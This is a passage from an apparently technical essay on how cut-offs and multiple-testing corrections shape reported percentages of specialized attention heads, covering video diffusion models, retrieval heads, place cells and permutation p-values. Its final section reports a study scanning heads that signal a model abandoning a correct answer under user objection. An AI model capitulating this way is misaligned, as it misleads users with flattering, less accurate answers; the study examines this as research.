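The next table repeats both calculations for other cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Heads above it | After all scores rise by 0.05 | After adding noise instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 512 | 708 | 512 |
| 0.4 | 162 | 316 | 246 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 68 | 81 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6 | 17 |

Moving the cut-off by a given amount changes the count by a larger factor when the cut-off is already high. A researcher who raises the cut-off to be safe therefore gets a shorter list of heads but a less stable percentage.

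The count is much more stable when the scores fall into two separate groups. Suppose 51 heads score around 0.8 and the other 973 score around 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. Any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.6 gives 51 heads. With the cut-off at 0.5, neither the rise of 0.05 nor the added noise changes the expected count by even one head. A histogram of the scores usually shows which case applies.

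### A census of heads in video models

*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (Ha, Anik and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable a count can be when many heads lie near the cut-off. Video diffusion models produce video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The team trained models of three sizes from scratch, three times each, using the STDiT design from the open-source Open-Sora project. Some heads in this design relate places within a frame. The study covers the others, called temporal heads, which relate frames to one another.

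The videos had 16 frames, so a temporal head gives each frame a row of 16 attention weights. The team scored how concentrated these weights are:

concentration = 1 − average of H(p) / log 16, where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here p is one row of weights, and H(p) is its entropy, which is highest when the weights are equal. A head scores 0 if it spreads its attention evenly over all 16 frames, 0.25 if over eight, 0.5 if over four, 0.75 if over two, and 1 if it always attends to a single frame. The score does not depend on which frames the head attends to.

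Each model was saved up to 60 times during training, so every head has a curve of scores. Ha and colleagues selected a head if it met two conditions. Its curve had to bend more sharply than nearly all of 20,000 simulated curves without a bend, after a correction for the number of heads tested. Its concentration also had to rise by more than 0.1 between the first and last measurement.

For the largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters and 588 temporal heads, this rule selected 75 heads (12.8%) in one run and 26 (4.4%) in another that differed only in its random seed. In a third run, it selected 23. The table shows how many heads met each condition in the four runs that the paper analyses most closely. The last column gives the count when the required rise is 0.05, which the team used in a separate analysis.

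| Run | Heads | Passed the corrected test | Rose by more than 0.1 | Both | Passed the test and rose by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760M, run A | 448 | 232 | 28 | 16 (3.6%) | 23 |
| 760M, run B | 448 | 226 | 69 | 23 (5.1%) | 40 |
| 1.03B, run A | 588 | 369 | 153 | 75 (12.8%) | 136 |
| 1.03B, run B | 588 | 496 | 44 | 26 (4.4%) | 68 |

Ha and colleagues attribute the gap between 75 and 26 to the many heads whose concentration rises by about 0.1. Small differences between runs put these heads above the cut-off in one run and below it in the other. The last column supports this. In run B of the 1.03B model, 42 heads passed the test with a rise between 0.05 and 0.1, compared with 26 with a larger rise. In run A, the average rise among the 75 selected heads was only 0.15.

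Borderline heads probably don't explain the whole difference, though. If each head varied independently, most of the variation would cancel out over 588 heads, but run A still has twice as many heads as run B at the lower cut-off, so many heads in run A must have moved up together. If the changes in concentration were normally distributed with the same spread in both runs, the average change would have to be 0.8 standard deviations higher in run A to put 153 heads above 0.1, compared with 44 in run B. A general sharpening of attention may be one cause. Ha and colleagues note that sharpening would raise the score even if each head's ranking of the frames stayed the same.

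Ha and colleagues attribute most of the sparsity of specialized heads to the required rise of 0.1. The table shows that the corrected test alone keeps between 226 and 496 heads, or half to 84% of the total. That test checks only whether a curve bends, so a head whose concentration falls can pass too. Ha and colleagues also suspect that it passes heads too easily, partly because it treats unevenly spaced measurements as evenly spaced. For a head that starts with perfectly even attention, a rise of 0.1 is equivalent to narrowing its attention from 16 frames to about 12. A different required rise would change the share of heads counted as specialized in the same models.

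A small group of heads became much more concentrated in every run. Each version of the rule that the team registered in advance kept at least three heads per run. In run A of the 760M model, the average concentration of the 16 selected heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488, while the average across all heads fell from 0.252 to 0.110. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would have missed the increase.

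The number of selected heads in the first temporal block was also fairly stable, at 8 of 16 in both runs of the 760M model and 10 and 12 of 21 in the two runs of the 1.03B model. The difference between the 1.03B model's totals, 75 and 26, therefore comes from the later blocks, which had 65 selected heads in one run and 14 in the other. These two runs shared nine heads at the same position in the network, compared with 3.3 expected by chance. Six of the nine were in the first block, where the overlap was no greater than chance.

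The attention patterns also recurred. Of 34 selected heads that the team examined in the 760M runs, 20 ended up attending mostly to the same frame and 13 to a neighbouring frame. One head in the first block attended to the next frame in run A and to the previous frame in run B. The study gives good evidence that some temporal heads specialize, that many of them are in the first block, and that they develop a few typical patterns. The evidence for any particular percentage is much weaker, and Ha and colleagues decline to claim a universal one.

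### Retrieval heads and the cut-off of 0.1

Retrieval heads find a needed item far back in a text and help copy it into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term and the most widely used cut-off in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked the model a question that the needle answers. A head counts as copying a needle token if it attends most to that token while the model is writing the same token. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that it copies, averaged over about 600 tests. Wu and colleagues called a head a retrieval head if it scored at least 0.1.

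Wu and colleagues put the share of retrieval heads below 5% in their summary. Their main text gives 3% to 6% for scores above 0.1, while a figure caption gives less than 5% for scores above 0.5. The paper that introduced the best-known percentage for retrieval heads therefore gives two very different cut-offs for it. Wu and colleagues also report that 45% to 73% of heads scored exactly zero and that 25% to 52% scored between zero and 0.1. At least four times as many heads scored between zero and 0.1 as above 0.1, so lowering the cut-off slightly could raise the percentage considerably if many of them scored just under 0.1.

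Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, kept the cut-off of 0.1 but used a simpler score, which measures how often a head's most-attended token is in the needle just before the model answers. That token no longer has to be the one the model writes next. Bayram applied this score to four models, using three random seeds to generate the test texts.

| Model | Heads | Retrieval heads with each seed | Share with the first seed |
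|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 42, 36, 33 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 47, 49, 50 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 59, 58, 63 | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | 87, 81, 85 | 8.5% |

The counts change only moderately with the seed, and the four models keep the same order. The counts also vary with text length and the cut-off. The count for OLMo-2 ranged from 81 to 95 across Bayram's experiments with different text lengths. Bayram repeated the main analysis with cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.3 and reports that its conclusions held, but gives no counts for the other cut-offs.

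The cut-off probably matters more in some of these models than in others. In Qwen2.5-7B, 86% of the heads scored exactly zero and about 110 scored above it, so even the lowest possible cut-off could only about double the count of 59. In OLMo-2, most heads have some retrieval score, so a lower cut-off could add hundreds. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) also found that some model families have much sparser retrieval scores than others. Its training method, which uses retrieval heads, worked better in the models with sparser scores.

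#### Two detectors, the same number of heads

Bayram also compared the simpler score with a stricter one, which measures attention from the tokens of the correct answer back to the needle. For each score, Bayram listed the same number of top-scoring heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 36% of the heads on each list were also on the other, and these shared heads made up only 22% of the distinct heads across the two lists. In OLMo-2, the figures were about 64% and 47%.

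The two lists have the same length, so they give the same percentage of retrieval heads, even though most of their heads differ in Qwen2.5-7B. If two studies report the same percentage, that is therefore weak evidence that they found the same thing. Bayram's main conclusions held with both scores, but they are about how groups of heads behave, so they don't require every head on the list to be correctly identified.

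#### Why OLMo-2 has 87 retrieval heads in one place and 449 in another

Bayram counted retrieval heads in 45 copies of OLMo-2 that its developers had published from different points in training. The count stayed near 100 until the model had been trained on about two trillion tokens. It then rose to between 300 and 449 (29% to 44% of all heads), but the finished model has only 87.

The paper does not explain the difference. According to the text, Bayram ran the same procedure on all 45 copies. But the appendix that traces each count to its settings leaves these runs out, and the list of settings gives neither a text length nor a cut-off for them.

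A different text length seems unlikely to be the cause, since the lengths Bayram tried elsewhere changed the count by no more than about 15%. Storing the model's weights at higher precision changed it only from 87 to 90. The second stage of training is a more likely cause, because the finished model went through it and the 45 copies all come from the first stage. Many heads may have scored slightly above 0.1 at the end of the first stage and slightly below it after the second.

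At training step 700,000, the count fell to 112, although the copies before and after it had between 300 and 400. Hundreds of heads are unlikely to have lost an ability and regained it so quickly. More likely, many of them scored close to the cut-off and moved across it together, or something was wrong with this copy or its measurement. Counts at a cut-off of 0.3, or a histogram of the scores, would probably show which explanation is right.

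Until then, there is reason to doubt Bayram's conclusion that retrieval heads form abruptly after two trillion tokens. The finished model has slightly fewer of them than the copies from before the jump, yet it answered every question correctly in Bayram's tests with texts of up to 4,096 tokens, so it doesn't need hundreds of heads scoring above 0.1 to retrieve a needle.

#### More heads, or the same heads with higher scores

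Two other studies from 2026 followed retrieval heads through continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model further, often on longer texts. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) applied the cut-off of 0.1 to small models (0.6 billion parameters). The average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7 in one configuration and from 5 to 6.3 in another. All the original retrieval heads were still above the cut-off afterwards.

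*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) instead compared the 30 highest-scoring heads at successive points in training. The first two lists shared 24 heads, and later pairs shared at least 28. The paper concludes that continued pretraining mainly strengthens heads that already retrieve.

These findings are compatible. If training raises the scores of existing heads, a few that were just below 0.1 will rise above it, and a researcher with a fixed cut-off will report new retrieval heads. A researcher who always takes the top 30 cannot find an increase, because the count is always 30. Neither method can distinguish a head that has acquired the ability from one that has become slightly better at it. Making that distinction requires comparing each head's score before and after training.

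*Head Dimension Matters* also shows that the percentage of retrieval heads can change when their count barely changes. Models with wider heads had fewer heads in total but about as many retrieval heads, so a larger share of their heads were retrieval heads.

#### Scores that change from one token to the next

A retrieval score is an average over many tokens, so a head that scores 0.1 might copy a random tenth of all tokens, or it might reliably copy only one kind of token, such as place names. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this by recording which heads are copying at each token of the answer.

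They compared these heads with the 20 that had the highest average scores, using Bayram's measure of overlap. The average overlap ranged from 18% to 46% across five models. The sets of copying heads overlapped by 28% to 51% from one token to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval was spread about as widely as if 45 heads had contributed equally.

When Lin and colleagues switched off the heads that were copying at each step, Llama-3.1-8B lost more of its ability to find the needle than when they switched off an equal number of heads with high average scores. Some heads with low averages therefore seem to matter for particular tokens, and a cut-off on the average misses them. More heads retrieve at some point than at any one moment, so a paper that reports a percentage of retrieval heads should state the period it covers as well as the cut-off.

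### How neuroscientists count place cells

Neuroscientists have had the same problem for decades with place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Many studies of rodents use a score called spatial information, which measures how many bits of information about the animal's position each spike (one firing of the neuron) carries. If an animal spends equal time everywhere on a track, a cell that fires evenly over half the track and nowhere else scores 1 bit. The score falls to 0.5 bits if the cell fires evenly over 71% of the track, and to 0.25 bits if it fires evenly over 84%.

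Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans*, list cut-offs of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 bits from earlier rodent studies. In their recordings from people with epilepsy who moved along a virtual track, 10.1% of the neurons scored above 0.25 bits and 0.34% above 0.5. Choosing between these two accepted cut-offs changes the share of human neurons counted as place cells about thirtyfold. The team used the lower one because the higher one would have left almost no human cells to compare with rat cells.

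In the rats, 67% of the neurons counted as place cells when the cut-off was 0.25 bits of spatial information. The share was 74% when the team instead compared each neuron's spatial information with the same measure on shuffled data. It was 84% with an analysis of variance, which tests whether the average firing rate differs between locations, again using shuffled data for comparison. The last two methods agreed well on neurons with very low or very high scores in the analysis of variance and disagreed most about neurons close to its cut-off, as expected if the choice of method mainly affects borderline cases.

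Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells*, tested four methods on simulated data with 20 place cells and 80 other cells, so the true share of place cells was 20%. Applying the earlier formula for the flagged share to each method's error rates gives the percentage that method would report.

| Method | What makes a cell a place cell | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Share it would report |
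|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Peak activity in the top 1% of shuffled data | About 100% | 1% | 21% |
| Information | Spatial information in the top 5% of shuffled data | About 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Stability | Similar activity in both halves of the session | About 100% | 24% | 39% |
| Combination | Several fixed requirements for size, strength and reliability | 79% | 0% | 16% |

The figures for the stability method apply to sessions in which the mouse ran the track 100 times. With fewer runs, its false positive rate was lower. Grijseels and colleagues think averaging over more runs also removes noise from cells without a place field, so the two halves of a session become more alike in those cells too. In the example with noisy head scores, by contrast, more data reduced the number of false positives. The peak and information methods had the same false positive rates however often the mouse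 ran, because they compare each cell with shuffled versions of the same recording.

Grijseels and colleagues write that up to 23% of the cells identified by the stability method would be false positives. This seems to confuse the share of non-place cells that pass with the share of identified cells that are false positives. If 24% of the 80 non-place cells pass, there are about 19 false positives alongside 20 real place cells, so nearly half of the identified cells are false positives.

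The four methods found very different numbers of place cells in real recordings from mice, and their lists overlapped little. Neuroscientists have not settled on one criterion, but Zhang and colleagues could tabulate the criteria used in more than 30 studies because most of those studies state them precisely.

### Five ways to place a cut-off

Researchers who sweep attention heads mostly choose their cut-offs in one of five ways. Each keeps a different quantity fixed.

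| Basis for the cut-off | What stays the same between models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | The number itself | The number may mean something else for another score or model |
| Percentile of a null distribution | The false positive rate | With enough data, very weak effects pass |
| Gap or bend in the sorted scores | The procedure | A bend can appear without a separate group of heads |
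| Top percentage or top number | The share or number of heads | The researcher has decided the prevalence in advance |
| Smallest effect of interest | The size of the effect | Someone has to justify the size, and noise can carry heads over it |

A conventional cut-off makes studies comparable as long as they use the same score on similar tests. The 0.1 cut-off for retrieval heads is now used with different scores. In Wu and colleagues' study, a head reached it by copying a tenth of the needle's tokens, while in Bayram's a head only has to attend to any part of the needle in a tenth of the tests. Bayram's condition is easier to meet, which may partly explain why the percentages reported for Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2 are higher than those of Wu and colleagues. The two studies also tested different models, so the papers alone cannot show how much of the difference is due to the score.

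A percentile of the null distribution has a clear statistical meaning and adjusts automatically when a score has a high background. It is the best choice for deciding whether a head differs from the null at all. Heads in a trained network often pass this test easily. For example, many were above Xu's noise floor for induction. Doubling the number of prompts also makes weaker effects detectable, so the flagged share can keep growing with the dataset even though the model stays the same.

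A wide gap in the scores, such as the one in Balogh's data, is the most convincing basis for a count. A bend in the curve of ranked scores is much weaker evidence. One way to find a bend is to plot the scores from highest to lowest, draw a straight line between the two ends, and put the cut-off where the curve falls furthest below the line. With 1,024 scores drawn from a single normal distribution, this procedure would flag 86 heads, about 8%, even though there is no separate group to find. A researcher could easily mistake these for a sparse set of specialized heads. Li and colleagues' rule for induction heads reduces this risk by requiring a fixed minimum score.

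Taking a top percentage is sensible when the purpose is to compare lists. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. They took the top 3% of heads for recognizing which answers are possible, for picking the correct one, and for induction. The induction heads overlapped far more with the heads that recognize possible answers than with those that pick the correct one. Because the lists are the same length, these overlaps can be compared fairly with each other and with chance. Two unrelated lists of 31 heads in a model with 1,024 would share about one head. The result doesn't depend on 3% being the true share of any of these heads.

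Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) labelled the heads of GPT-2 small by function in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They found far more previous-token heads and induction heads than duplicate-token heads. Because a looser rule gave too many heads, they considered only the ten highest-scoring heads of each of the two common types, and labelled those that did not already have another function. The resulting set of 36 labelled heads, a quarter of the model's heads, served as the correct answers in a test of their method. The top-ten limit means that some heads with a fairly high induction score count as wrong answers in that test.

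The smallest effect of interest is the only one of the five based on how strong a behaviour must be to matter. A researcher might, for example, call a head a retrieval head only if it copies at least a fifth of the needle. The researcher should give a reason for the choice, such as how much worse the model's answers get without the head. The rise of 0.1 in the study by Ha and colleagues is a cut-off of this kind, although the paper gives no reason for choosing 0.1 rather than 0.05 or 0.2.

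Such a cut-off also needs an allowance for noise. A head whose true score is exactly at the cut-off will pass about half the time, and in the example at the start of this section, most of the heads that passed had true scores below it. The researcher could require a measured score far enough above 0.5 to rule out chance. With noise of 0.1 and the usual 5% error rate, that means a score above 0.66. Only about five heads would then pass, although 23 have true scores above 0.5. Readers could trust this shorter list more, but the reported percentage would be far too low.

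## Correcting for hundreds of heads tested at once

Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 heads have the feature, and the cut-off has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The search flags 40 of those 50 heads and about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the flagged heads are false positives. The researcher counts 88 heads and reports 8.8%, although the true share is 5%.

Several statistical procedures tighten a cut-off to account for the number of tests. They limit different kinds of error, and none was designed to estimate what percentage of heads have the feature.

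### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 heads and an error rate of 5%, a head needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less to pass. The probability of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for each head, so it is at most 1,000 × 0.00005, or 5%.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected proportion of false positives among the positive results instead. In a sweep, this false discovery rate is the expected fraction of flagged heads that lack the feature. Their procedure has four steps:

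1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit equal to its rank times the error rate, divided by the number of tests.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
4. Flag that head and all heads with smaller p-values.

The table applies both corrections to ten heads at an error rate of 0.05. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005 for every head.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Uncorrected | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
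|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | pass | pass | – |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | pass | pass | – |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | pass | pass | – |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.030 | pass | – | – |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.035 | pass | – | – |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.040 | – | – | – |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.045 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.050 | – | – | – |

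Seven heads pass without correction, five under Benjamini–Hochberg and two under Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value that is below its limit, then passes that head and every head with a smaller p-value. If the third p-value were 0.018, it would be above its limit, but the head would still pass because the fifth p-value is below its limit.

If no head has the feature, every flagged head is a false positive, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise, as Benjamini and Hochberg point out, the false discovery rate is smaller, so a procedure that limits only this rate can flag more heads.

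### What the corrections do to the percentage

To apply the corrections to the 1,000-head example, suppose the scores of heads without the feature follow a normal distribution, and those of heads with it follow one with the same spread but a higher average. A sensitivity of 80% at a false positive rate of 5% then means the averages are 2.49 standard deviations apart. If the spread comes entirely from measurement noise, using four times as many prompts would halve the standard deviation, so the averages would be twice as many standard deviations apart.

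| Rule | Heads flagged | False positives among them | Reported share | Reported share with four times as many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 5% | 88 | 48 | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% | about 12 | 0.6 | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| Bonferroni, 5% | about 4 | 0.05 | 0.4% | 4.3% |

The true share is 5% throughout. With the original number of prompts, both corrections turn an overestimate into a much larger underestimate, because they miss most of the heads that have the feature. With more prompts, the corrected shares approach 5%. The uncorrected share gets slightly worse, because the sweep now finds all 50 heads that have the feature and still adds 48 that don't.

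A paper that reports a percentage of heads should limit the false discovery rate rather than the family-wise error rate. One false positive among 50 flagged heads hardly changes the percentage, so avoiding it doesn't justify missing many heads that have the feature. But limiting false positives doesn't correct for the heads a test misses. The result of 12 heads supports the claim that at least about 1% of the heads have the feature, and a paper that reported "1.2% of heads" without "at least" would understate the share by a factor of four.

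The family-wise error rate suits the question of whether any head has the feature. Physicists face a similar choice between error rates when they look for a new particle at many possible masses. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) recommends limiting the false discovery rate when screening for candidates, and the stricter family-wise error rate in the follow-up that produces a discovery claim. Particle physicists mostly use the family-wise error rate because they usually expect at most one signal and want to know whether it exists.

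### The max-statistic correction

The max-statistic correction also limits the family-wise error rate, but it takes the cut-off directly from shuffled data:

1. Shuffle the labels, using the same shuffle for every head.
2. Compute the score of every head and write down only the highest.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times.
4. Set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima.
5. Flag every head whose score on the real labels is above the cut-off.

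If no head has the feature, the highest real score follows the same distribution as the shuffled maxima, so it exceeds the cut-off about 5% of the time. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, uses this correction because it picks the best of 1,089 locations in the model. It shuffles the labels repeatedly, records the highest correlation across all locations each time, and compares the highest real correlation with those maxima.

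*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows why a maximum should be compared with other maxima. The paper measured how heads in four layers of a language model responded to a change of instruction. The largest response in the layer of interest was 4.5 times the median response in the other three. But when the paper shuffled the 96 heads among the layers, a randomly chosen layer still scored 3.46 on the same ratio, because the largest of many values is well above the median. Comparing median with median gave a ratio of 1.90, and comparing maximum with maximum gave 1.16. The paper reports 1.90 as its result.

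The max-statistic correction sets too high a cut-off for precise heads when other heads have much noisier scores, because the noisy heads produce most of the maxima. Researchers can avoid this by dividing each head's score by the spread of its own shuffled scores before taking the maximum.

### Heads in the same layer are not independent

Heads in a layer read the same input, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. This makes the number of false positives much less predictable, though the average stays the same. Suppose that none of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B has the feature and that the 32 heads in each layer always score alike. An uncorrected 5% cut-off still flags 51 heads on average, but in blocks of 32. About a fifth of such searches would flag no heads, and others would flag 64 or 96. A researcher who finds 64 heads concentrated in two layers could easily mistake this for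 evidence of specialization.

Bonferroni remains valid however the heads depend on each other, but dependence makes it stricter than necessary. In this extreme case the sweep amounts to 32 tests, so a limit of 0.0016 would be enough, but Bonferroni sets it at 0.00005. The max-statistic correction accounts for the dependence automatically, because heads that move together in the real data also move together in the shuffled data.

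Benjamini–Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence, in which a high score for one head makes high scores for others more likely. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that one-sided tests fail this condition if any two are negatively correlated, and two-sided tests fail it if they are correlated at all. A sweep that tests whether each head helps or harms a behaviour uses two-sided tests. The guarantee doesn't cover such a sweep, though the procedure may still work well.

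Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that a stricter version works under any dependence. As *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) summarizes it, the researcher runs the same procedure at a lower error rate, namely the original one divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

where m is the number of tests. The sum is about 7.5 for 1,000 heads, so a nominal 5% becomes 0.67%. For the ten p-values in the table it is 2.93, and only the smallest p-value passes. The general guarantee can thus cost more than Bonferroni, which passed two. Ha and colleagues tried this version in their census of video models, and the number of selected heads in one run fell from 75 to 33.

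#### Comparing groups of heads

Dependence between heads is a bigger problem when a researcher treats heads as separate observations in a single test. Bayram compared the query weights (the weights that produce a head's queries) of retrieval heads and other heads in LLaMA-2-7B. The retrieval heads' weights were larger by 0.47 standard deviations, and an ordinary t-test on the 1,024 heads gave a p-value of 0.000007.

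The t-test does not account for layers. If some layers have large query weights in all their heads, and the retrieval heads happen to be in those layers, the two groups will differ even if retrieval is unrelated to weight size. Bayram therefore shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "other" only among heads in the same layer, 10,000 times. Each layer keeps its number of retrieval heads, so any difference between layers also appears in the shuffled data. The p-value rose to 0.43, which means that 43% of the shuffles gave a difference at least as large as the observed one.

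| Model | Difference in query weights (standard deviations) | p-value from shuffling within layers | Correlation with retrieval score within layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.9998 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.49 | 0.0003 | −0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.18 |

The differences in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B remain significant under the stricter test, although they go in opposite directions. Bayram concludes that the two Llama models show no effect. This is reasonable for LLaMA-2, but the p-value of 0.9998 for Llama-3.1 is suspicious because almost every shuffle gave a larger difference than the real one. That would be very unusual if the labels were unrelated to the weights.

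A likely explanation is that the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1 are in layers with large query weights but have smaller query weights than the other heads in those layers. The two effects would nearly cancel in the overall difference, while the shuffled data would keep only the effect of the layer. The negative correlation within layers supports this. If this explanation is right, the test missed an effect because it measured how far each difference was from zero rather than from the average of the shuffled differences.

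The right unit to count depends on the claim. *Gathered, Not Admitted* gives no p-value for its comparison between layers because a claim about a layer needs a sample of layers. The paper measured only four layers, and the 96 heads in them don't make that sample larger.

### How many shuffles a small p-value needs

A researcher who shuffles the labels 1,000 times and finds no shuffled score as high as the real one may be tempted to report a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is wrong. The real labelling is itself one of the possible labellings. If the feature is absent, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the m shuffled scores and itself. The formula given earlier for random networks therefore applies to shuffles too, with b for the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one:

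(b + 1) / (m + 1)

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives proofs and the conditions under which the formula is exact. One condition is that no shuffle repeats another shuffle or the original labelling.

Adding one to both b and m hardly matters in a single test, but it matters a great deal in a sweep. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, none of them related to the disease, with 1,000 shuffles per gene. Without the added ones, the formula b/m gives a p-value of exactly zero for about 30 genes. These 30 false positives remain significant after any correction for multiple testing, because zero is below every cut-off.

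With the right formula, the smallest possible p-value from m shuffles is 1/(m + 1). Bonferroni over 1,600 heads requires a p-value of at most 0.05/1,600, or 1 in 32,000, so the researcher needs at least 31,999 shuffles before any head can pass, however strong its effect. Benjamini–Hochberg can work with fewer shuffles if many heads have the feature. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so either no heads pass or at least 32 of the 1,600 do.

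*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ran into this limit with far fewer tests. The paper compared heads selected for their role in processing images with random sets of heads from the same layers, in 12 settings. It first used 20 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, requires the smallest of 12 p-values to be at most 0.0042, so no result could have passed.

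For two of the settings, the paper then used 250 random sets. The selected heads beat all of them and were 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the random average. The corrected p-value was 0.048 in both settings, the smallest that 250 random sets allow, so the p-value alone makes a large effect look borderline.

Accounting for dependence between items can also limit how small a p-value can get. *Readable, Faithful, Used* reports an experiment with 240 items per condition, which came from 12 pairs of personas with 20 questions each. It treats the pair as the unit and tests an effect by reversing its sign in every possible combination of pairs. There are 4,096 combinations, so a one-sided p-value can't be below about 0.00024. That limit is low enough for a few tests but would be too high for a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level over more than 204 heads.

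The max-statistic correction largely avoids the problem because it needs only one percentile for the whole model. With 200 shuffles, the cut-off is close to the tenth-highest maximum.

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) examined how Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 heads, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. Saha Roy replaced each head's output with its average and measured how much the model's preference for the code it had written fell. Resampling the summaries gave p-values too coarse for a correction, and a test on pure noise produced 13 discoveries. Saha Roy instead averaged each head's effect within each of 100 summaries and ran a t-test on the 100 averages. A t-test can give p-values as small as Bonferroni requires, but it assumes that the average effect is roughly normally distributed, even far out in the tails.

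Too few shuffles can also make a test too lenient, because a cut-off estimated from a few values is noisy. When Saha Roy ran a positive control on an earlier score, 73 of 100 summaries passed when the null distribution had 20 draws, but only 44 passed when it had 200.

### A scan for heads that signal a change of answer

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Adil applied the max-statistic correction to every attention head in eight models. They wanted to know whether a model's internal activity shows that it is about to give up a correct answer because a user objects. They drew on a pool of 568 trivia questions and followed each answer with four kinds of objection: simple doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), an appeal to authority, an emotional appeal and an appeal to what other people think.

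The analysis uses questions on which the same model changed to a wrong answer after some objections and kept its original answer after others. For each head, Aamir and Adil took the average difference in output between the two outcomes, measured at the last token of the prompt. They checked whether this difference predicted the outcome on a question they had left out. They scored the predictions with the ranking probability described earlier, on which guessing gives 0.5. To build the null distribution, they shuffled the outcomes within each question 200 times.

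| Model | Heads | Best head's score | Max-statistic cut-off | Heads above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 576 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 3 (0.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 12 (1.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,920 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 4 (0.2%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0 |
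| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 6 (0.6%) |

The best head in the smallest model scored 0.742. Only 17 questions were usable for that model, and with so little data, the best of 336 heads scores that high in about one shuffle in 20, so a paper that reported the score alone would make it look like stronger evidence than it is.

Aamir and Adil also tested the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their output. The best head scored higher than the best layer in seven of the eight models (they report all eight, but their figures for Llama-3.2-3B are 0.650 for the head and 0.655 for the layer). They attribute this to selection, because the best of several hundred heads is more likely to score well by luck than the best of about 30 layers.

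The three heads in Qwen2.5-3B may also be false positives. The correction allows a 5% chance of at least one false positive in each model, so the chance of at least one across eight models is about a third, if the models are independent. Aamir and Adil treat the three heads as noise because the best is only 0.006 above the cut-off and they are scattered across layers 2, 29 and 35.

#### Over half the heads in the first layer

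The scan's results would have been very different without the max-statistic correction. The separate cut-offs described earlier were two standard deviations above each head's average shuffled score. If the shuffled scores were normally distributed, about 2% of heads without the feature would pass these cut-offs. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B, 16 of 28 heads (57%) passed. The share was 25% in the middle third of the same model, and 22% to 23% in the first layers of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

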